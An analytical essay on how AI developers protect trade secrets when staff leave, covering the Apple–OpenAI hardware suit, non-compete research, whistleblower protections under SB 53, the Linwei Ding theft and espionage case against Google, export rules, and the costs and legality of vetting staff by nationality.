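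Courts accept indirect evidence. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive of taking source code to a competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced self-driving only ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, and an expert said that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The competitor also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. The judge granted an injunction.

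That reasoning is weaker in AI, where companies often arrive at similar methods at about the same time. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a recruit passed on a method and, if so, an 80 per cent chance that the rival would release a matching feature within three months. If the rival had only a 10 per cent chance of releasing the feature in that time without the leak, its release raises the probability of a leak from 20 to 67 per cent. If that chance was 40 per cent, the probability rises only to 33 per cent, which is not enough to win a civil case.

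The recovery share *r* in the earlier formula is therefore probably close to zero when a recruit takes know-how to a rival in California, unless the developer finds evidence of what the rival itself did.

### How Apple got further

Apple says it has such evidence against OpenAI, which it sued over hardware in the same federal district on 10 July 2026. According to The Next Web, Apple claims that Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former Apple vice president, told Apple staff to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions at their job interviews. If Apple can prove this, it will have shown that a senior executive asked for secrets on OpenAI's behalf, which xAI could not allege about a recruiter. A court can also compare physical parts much more easily than training methods.

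*Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* (Schliep, 2026) reports that in October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some evidence early and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken". The order covers copies of devices that investigators had already made, and the checklists and guides that OpenAI used to interview Apple staff, according to TuttoTech's *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026). Davila refused early access to OpenAI's research on batteries and metal finishes, and found one of Apple's definitions of its own information too vague.

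On 14 October, after Judge Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, OpenAI promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. It took Apple 96 days to get this promise. Apple has since said that the court "ordered" OpenAI to stop, but OpenAI made the promise voluntarily. The judge can still enforce it.

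Apple now claims that OpenAI stole at least 481 trade secrets, as Mekelburg reported in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has countersued. It is challenging several things, including Apple's confidentiality terms and a one-year ban on former staff recruiting old colleagues, according to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026). Neither company has proved its claims of theft, and the trial is due to start on 19 July 2027.

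### What the hiring company should do

A developer that hires from rivals can protect itself with fairly little effort. It should tell candidates in writing, before the first technical interview, not to bring or describe anything confidential, and repeat this in the offer letter. It should also tell interviewers not to ask for confidential information. After Lin's ruling, they can safely ask what someone worked on and what they are good at, but asking "which data did your last employer filter out?" is requesting a secret. A warning offers little protection if managers ignore it. OpenAI says that Tan told his staff not to use other companies' confidential information, but Apple accuses Tan of asking candidates for parts.

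Device checks are trickier, because a new employer that searches a recruit's laptop and opens a rival's files has acquired them. An outside specialist can do the search instead and report only whether there is a problem. The employer can also block personal cloud accounts on its network, so that old files don't sync to a new work laptop. It shouldn't simply tell the recruit to delete whatever turns up, because that can look like destroying evidence. The recruit's own lawyer can keep a copy and arrange for the files to be returned.

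The most burdensome precaution is to keep a recruit away from work that overlaps with their old job. Someone who designed a rival's data filtering could spend the first six months on testing models. This defeats much of the purpose of hiring them if the company wanted them for data filtering, so it makes most sense for people who held especially valuable secrets or whose old employer has already complained. After a complaint, the new employer can no longer say that it had no reason to suspect anything. For other recruits, the company can use dated research notes to show that a team had a method before the recruit arrived.

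### What happens when the law changes

Economists have studied these restraints by comparing places that changed their law with places that didn't. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, 2009) examines Michigan, which repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, when it rewrote its competition law in 1985. The paper uses patent records to follow inventors from one employer to another, and compares Michigan with other states that did not enforce such clauses.

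Inventors in Michigan became about 8 per cent less likely to change employers relative to the comparison states. The effect was largest for people with company-specific skills and for narrow specialists, which describes many frontier researchers.

An 8 per cent fall in departures would do little to protect a developer's secrets. On the 2025 estimate, about 18 per cent of OpenAI's staff left each year. An 8 per cent cut would lower that to 16.6 per cent, and if five people knew a secret, the chance that at least one of them would leave within a year would fall from 63 to 60 per cent. A non-compete also fails if people move somewhere that doesn't enforce it, and Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming (2015) later found that the Michigan change pushed inventors towards such states.

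Evidence from Hawaii, which banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, supports the same conclusion. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found in *Locked In?* (2022) that moves between jobs rose by 11 per cent and pay for new recruits by 4 per cent after the ban.

Ivan Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, found that stronger trade secret protection in American states went with more company spending on research, mainly among larger companies and those in high-technology industries. The states had adopted a model trade secret law at different times and in different forms, so Png scored how much each had strengthened protection and compared the score with companies' research spending.

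Restraints on movement, by contrast, seem to reduce innovation. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023) examined changes in state non-compete law between 1991 and 2014, and found that a typical move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16 to 19 per cent over ten years. Both findings can be true, because companies may spend more when nobody can steal their files, while ideas spread more slowly when people can't move. On this evidence, a legislator who wants more innovation should punish theft without restricting job changes.

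It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier AI. Two of the studies track patents, but many AI methods are not patented. A star AI researcher can probably find an employer willing to pay them while they wait out a one-year non-compete, which an engineer at a car company in 1985 rarely could. Many of the leading American developers are also in California, which banned non-competes before any of them existed, so no study has observed how they would use enforceable ones.

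### Limits on secrecy

Developers can't lawfully use these tools to stop staff from reporting crimes or certain dangers. Federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, and employers have to mention this protection in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement loses the right to extra damages and legal fees from that employee.

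OpenAI's exit agreements caused a public scandal in May 2024, when Vox reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and said the shares had made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Threatening to take back shares is much stronger than threatening to sue, because the company would not have to prove any loss.

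Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the ban on criticism unless it bound both sides. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that other OpenAI agreements discouraged staff from contacting the authorities. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that October. Anthropic also admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

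None of these changes allowed anyone to reveal a training method. A developer can drop a ban on criticism without weakening a duty of confidentiality, because the two cover different things. But they overlap when someone can explain a danger only by describing how the model works.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting breaches of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

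This protection is narrow. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. An engineer on a data team who suspects that a new training method makes a model more willing to help with weapons may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report a suspected breach of the law, but training a model badly may not be illegal.

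## When staff or secrets may go abroad

Lawsuits and injunctions work much less well when the former employee or the new employer is in another country. An American judge can order a company in Shanghai to stop using a secret, but has no power to inspect its computers. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments, so the developer would have to persuade a Chinese court to recognise the order. Chinese courts have recognised some American money judgments since 2017, but a developer shouldn't count on recognition when it sues a company the Chinese government wants to succeed.

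American courts have more power over a foreign company if it sells in the United States. In 2020 a Chicago jury awarded Motorola Solutions about $765 million against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker. Hytera had hired three of Motorola's engineers in Malaysia, who brought thousands of technical documents with them. An appeals court later let Motorola claim profits from sales outside the United States too. Hytera had American customers to lose, but a start-up that sells only in its home market can largely ignore an American court.

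A government may also support the recipient. The D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court in Washington, described such a case when it upheld Houston businessman Shan Shi's conviction for conspiring to steal trade secrets. In 2012 only four major companies, none of them Chinese, made a type of buoyancy module for deep-sea drilling, and the Chinese government sponsored a company to develop it. A sponsored company can pay an employee more than a secret is worth commercially, so it may outbid a developer that relies on retention pay.

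Criminal law adds the threat of prison, but usually only if police arrest the person before they leave the country. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, for example.

### What Linwei Ding copied

The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He helped develop software for Google's supercomputing data centres and had access to confidential information about their hardware and software. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He began in May 2022 and continued for about a year.

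Published counts of what he took vary. Prosecutors first alleged more than 500 files, later more than 1,000, and eventually 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. They treated only 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which probably refers to those 105 documents.

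The documents covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The Justice Department's list includes no model weights. A start-up in Shanghai would have struggled to get copies of Google's chips manufactured, so the most useful documents were probably those about running a large cluster, which also apply to other companies' chips.

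Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, around June 2022, and founded his own company, Zhisuan, in 2023. He did not tell Google about either company. In a document he circulated in November 2023, he wrote of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

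According to prosecutors' March 2024 indictment, Google noticed on 2 December 2023 that Ding was uploading more files while in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days after signing it, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. Google then learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors at a public event in Beijing. It locked him out of its network and found the earlier uploads. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight, and arrested him in March.

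### The signals Google missed

An alarm for sudden bursts of copying might well have missed Ding. Spread evenly over the year, 1,255 documents come to about 25 a week, which is not many for an engineer. His method was more unusual than the amount. Few people have a good reason to paste hundreds of internal documents into notes and convert the notes to PDFs, but software that checks only for copied files may not detect pasted text.

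The clearest warning sign Google missed was probably the use of his badge. Prosecutors said he had an intern swipe it at Google's office while he was in China, so that he would appear to be at work. If he used his work laptop in China, Google could have compared the office entry records with the laptop's connection locations. A mismatch can have an innocent explanation, such as software that disguises a connection's location, but a phone call is enough to check.

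Ding's business activities were also partly visible, since someone who searched in Chinese for his name and new company could have found his investor pitch. Running such searches on every employee would be intrusive, but asking people with access to sensitive material to declare outside jobs each year would not be. Ding might have lied, but a company can act more easily on a false declaration than on silence. Asking also gives honest employees a chance to mention a side project before it becomes a problem.

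Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that the company labelled confidential material inconsistently. They argued that Google had therefore not taken reasonable steps to keep the documents secret, as trade secret law requires. The jury rejected this, so wide internal access did not defeat the claim. But Google could have avoided most of the argument by restricting the documents to the teams that used them.

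The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft. Google did detect the upload in December 2023, but it discovered the previous year of copying only because it heard about the pitch. It had also accepted Ding's signature as proof of deletion, as xAI allegedly did with Xuechen Li about 20 months later.

### Theft and economic espionage

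On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on 14 counts, seven for each of two offences. Both require prosecutors to prove that someone knowingly took a trade secret. They differ in whom the person meant to benefit:

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Further proof needed | The person meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner | The person intended or knew that a foreign government, or an organisation or agent it controls, would benefit |
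| Longest prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Result for Ding | Seven convictions, which stand | Seven convictions, which the judge overturned |

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that prosecutors did not have to prove that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. They still had to prove what Ding intended or knew when he committed it. They dated the theft to between May 2022 and April 2023, but their main evidence that he wanted to work with the Chinese state came from later in 2023. He applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai that offers people incentives to bring their expertise to China, and promised to help the country match international levels of computing power.

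On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the Chinese government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. At most, by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

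A later theft date might have helped prosecutors, because Ding had already applied to the talent programme when he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer in December 2023. But prosecutors had not told the jury that this download was itself a theft. After the trial, they argued that it was part of the same continuing crime, which Chhabria doubted because he thought the theft was already complete in April. Even with the later date, prosecutors would have had to show that Ding expected the state to benefit, and wanting a government as a customer is weak evidence of that.

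Developers can't assume that a theft with links to China will count as espionage. In most cases the employee will take files to get a better job or start a company, and any benefit to a government will be indirect.

### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

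The sentence is light for a theft that prosecutors said could undercut a decade of Google's work, but it is more than the standard range of zero to six months. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says the judge thought that range too low. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, so the low range suggests the court attributed little loss to the copying. Ding's lawyers said he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

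The missing day may also matter because a theft sentence of a full year can make it very hard for a permanent resident to avoid deportation. Ding has been a permanent resident since 2021. Deporting him would send him, and whatever he remembers, to the country prosecutors were worried about.

Theft alone can bring a much longer sentence. Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling hacking tools to a Russian broker. He received more than seven years in prison, though he faced no espionage charge. Unlike Ding, he had completed sales, and prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million.

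The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal in Ding's case, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. No decision on either appeal appears to be public.

The government has also tried to punish the recipients directly. A law in effect since January 2023 lets it sanction foreign companies that knowingly take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. It first used the law in February 2026, against the broker in the Williams case (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). It used the law again on 19 October, against Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up investor) and three companies linked to MiraclePlus.

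The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing and says it had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Officials can impose sanctions without proving their case to a jury, which makes sanctions faster than a prosecution but more likely to hit the wrong company. Sanctions may worry an investor with foreign business partners, but would do little to a company with no money or customers outside China. The sanctions in this case came almost three years after Google discovered the copying, long enough for a recipient to use anything it had received.

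### Export rules

American export rules can apply to a secret even if no one steals it or takes it abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. An employer may therefore need a licence before it lets a Chinese engineer read certain technical documents in California.

The rule has large gaps, however. It does not cover permanent residents, so from 2021 it did not apply to what Google showed Ding. It also covers only technology on the government's control lists, which omit most methods for training AI models. When the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips in October 2023, it generally exempted sharing that technology with foreign staff in the United States.

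In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule controlling exports of the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies had to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No replacement that covers weights in general appears to be in force.

Older restrictions still apply, including those on dealing with embargoed countries and blacklisted companies. The Commerce Department also warned in May 2025 that Americans may need a licence to help train a model if they know it is for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An engineer who joins an ordinary Chinese AI company and takes no files probably breaks none of these rules.

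A working export rule on weights would make some prosecutions easier. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone deliberately sent or carried the file abroad without a licence, but not that it was a trade secret or that a government would benefit. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. The rule would also apply to American citizens. It would do much less to protect know-how, because a public regulation would have to describe the methods officials wanted to keep secret.

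### Vetting, travel and nationality

Developers have relied more on their own checks. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that companies including Google and OpenAI had stepped up staff vetting over concerns about Chinese espionage. A check at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, because Google hired him in 2019 and his known contacts with Chinese start-ups began three years later. It makes more sense to repeat a short check whenever someone gains access to more valuable material.

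Travel approval, which RAND recommends only at a high security level, has a similar use. It lets a company lend travellers an empty laptop, and it gives security staff a record to compare with badge entries and logins. It won't stop a determined thief, because a person who intends to emigrate can leave without approval. Requiring approval for every family visit would be a heavy burden on foreign staff, so a developer could limit the rule to people who hold its most valuable secrets and ask others only to leave their work devices at home.

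Some people would go further and keep certain nationalities away from sensitive work altogether. Suppose 300 of a developer's 1,000 staff come from one country, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of deliberately taking secrets abroad in a given year. Suppose also that this is ten times the rate among the other 700, which is a generous assumption for anyone who favours exclusion. The developer can then expect 0.74 thefts a year:

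300 × 1/500 + 700 × 1/5,000 = 0.6 + 0.14 = 0.74

Barring the 300 staff from that country from confidential work would prevent 81 per cent of the expected thefts, but it would exclude 500 people for each theft prevented in a year. If the developer instead limited its most valuable material to the 50 people who need it, 15 of them from that country, the expected number of thefts of that material would fall by 95 per cent, to 0.037 a year, and nobody would lose access because of their nationality. Even with a tenfold difference in risk, restricting access by need works better than excluding people by nationality.

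Exclusion may also be illegal. American law forbids discrimination by national origin. In many cases it also forbids discrimination by citizenship, unless another law requires it. Export rules do not justify all such discrimination. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

### China's limits on departures

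China has restricted AI researchers' travel, going further than any employer could. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. Around the same time, The Information reported that some staff at the AI developer DeepSeek had been told to hand in their passports.

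The restrictions later extended to company founders. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two co-founders of Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Manus is an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese law lets officials use national security grounds to stop citizens from leaving, but no published rule appears to specify which AI researchers this covers. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how many people the restrictions affect.

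An exit ban can protect the knowledge in someone's head more fully than any confidentiality agreement. It may also discourage people from coming back, because a Chinese researcher in California considering a job in Beijing has to ask whether they could leave again. A founder also has a reason to move abroad before the company becomes important. The United States has no comparable exit limit. The nearest equivalent is an October 2022 rule that requires American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before they help with some advanced chip production in China.

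### Does suspicion drive people away?

American developers would lose a lot if researchers from China left. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the closest thing to a test of the effects of suspicion. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases in December 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter had been convicted, partly because many of the others were abroad. Only 19 cases included a charge under the trade secret and espionage laws used against Ding.

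In several of the other cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding links with China. One of them, University of Tennessee professor Anming Hu, was acquitted, according to the American Institute of Physics. The judge doubted that Hu had understood NASA's restrictions on working with Chinese universities, so prosecutors could not prove that he meant to deceive anyone.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Their paper, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), reports that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and the survey had no comparison group of other scientists. Many of those who had thought about leaving may also stay.

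*Building a Wall Around Science* (Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, 2024) tracked what students did through CVs and publication records, and compared changes among ethnically Chinese students with changes among others. Between 2016 and 2019, Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to take a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The comparison makes this stronger evidence than the survey, but the period began well before the China Initiative, so the fall also reflects visa policy and worsening US-China relations.

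Established AI researchers seem harder to drive away. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, followed 100 leading AI researchers from China who were working in the United States in 2019, and found in 2025 that 87 still were. That is a loss of roughly 2 per cent a year, far below the rate at which people leave individual AI companies. These studies suggest that the United States loses more future recruits than current staff because of suspicion, and a developer is unlikely to notice those missing recruits in its own figures.

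A researcher who feels unwelcome can also change employer. Yao Shunyu, a physicist, left Anthropic in 2025 for Google DeepMind, a competitor a few miles away. He wrote that about 40 per cent of his reason for leaving was Anthropic's public statements about China, including its description of the country as an adversarial nation.

The case for some checks is still strong. In the Ding case, an employee spent a year copying files while setting up a foreign company, and government talent programmes reward people for bringing expertise with them. The disagreement is mostly about whom to check. Suppose close monitoring of the 300 employees in the earlier example halves their thefts, preventing 0.3 thefts a year. If it also makes an extra 1 per cent of them move abroad each year, three more people leave lawfully with whatever they remember, or ten for every theft prevented.

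One theft of a complete training system could still do more damage than those ten departures, especially if the people who left knew little of value. But checks based on what people do should avoid much of this loss. The main warning signs in Ding's case, such as a false badge record and an undeclared job as a chief executive, would have been just as suspicious whatever country the engineer came from.

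At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But he later upheld the theft convictions, and told Ding at sentencing that he had made a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".
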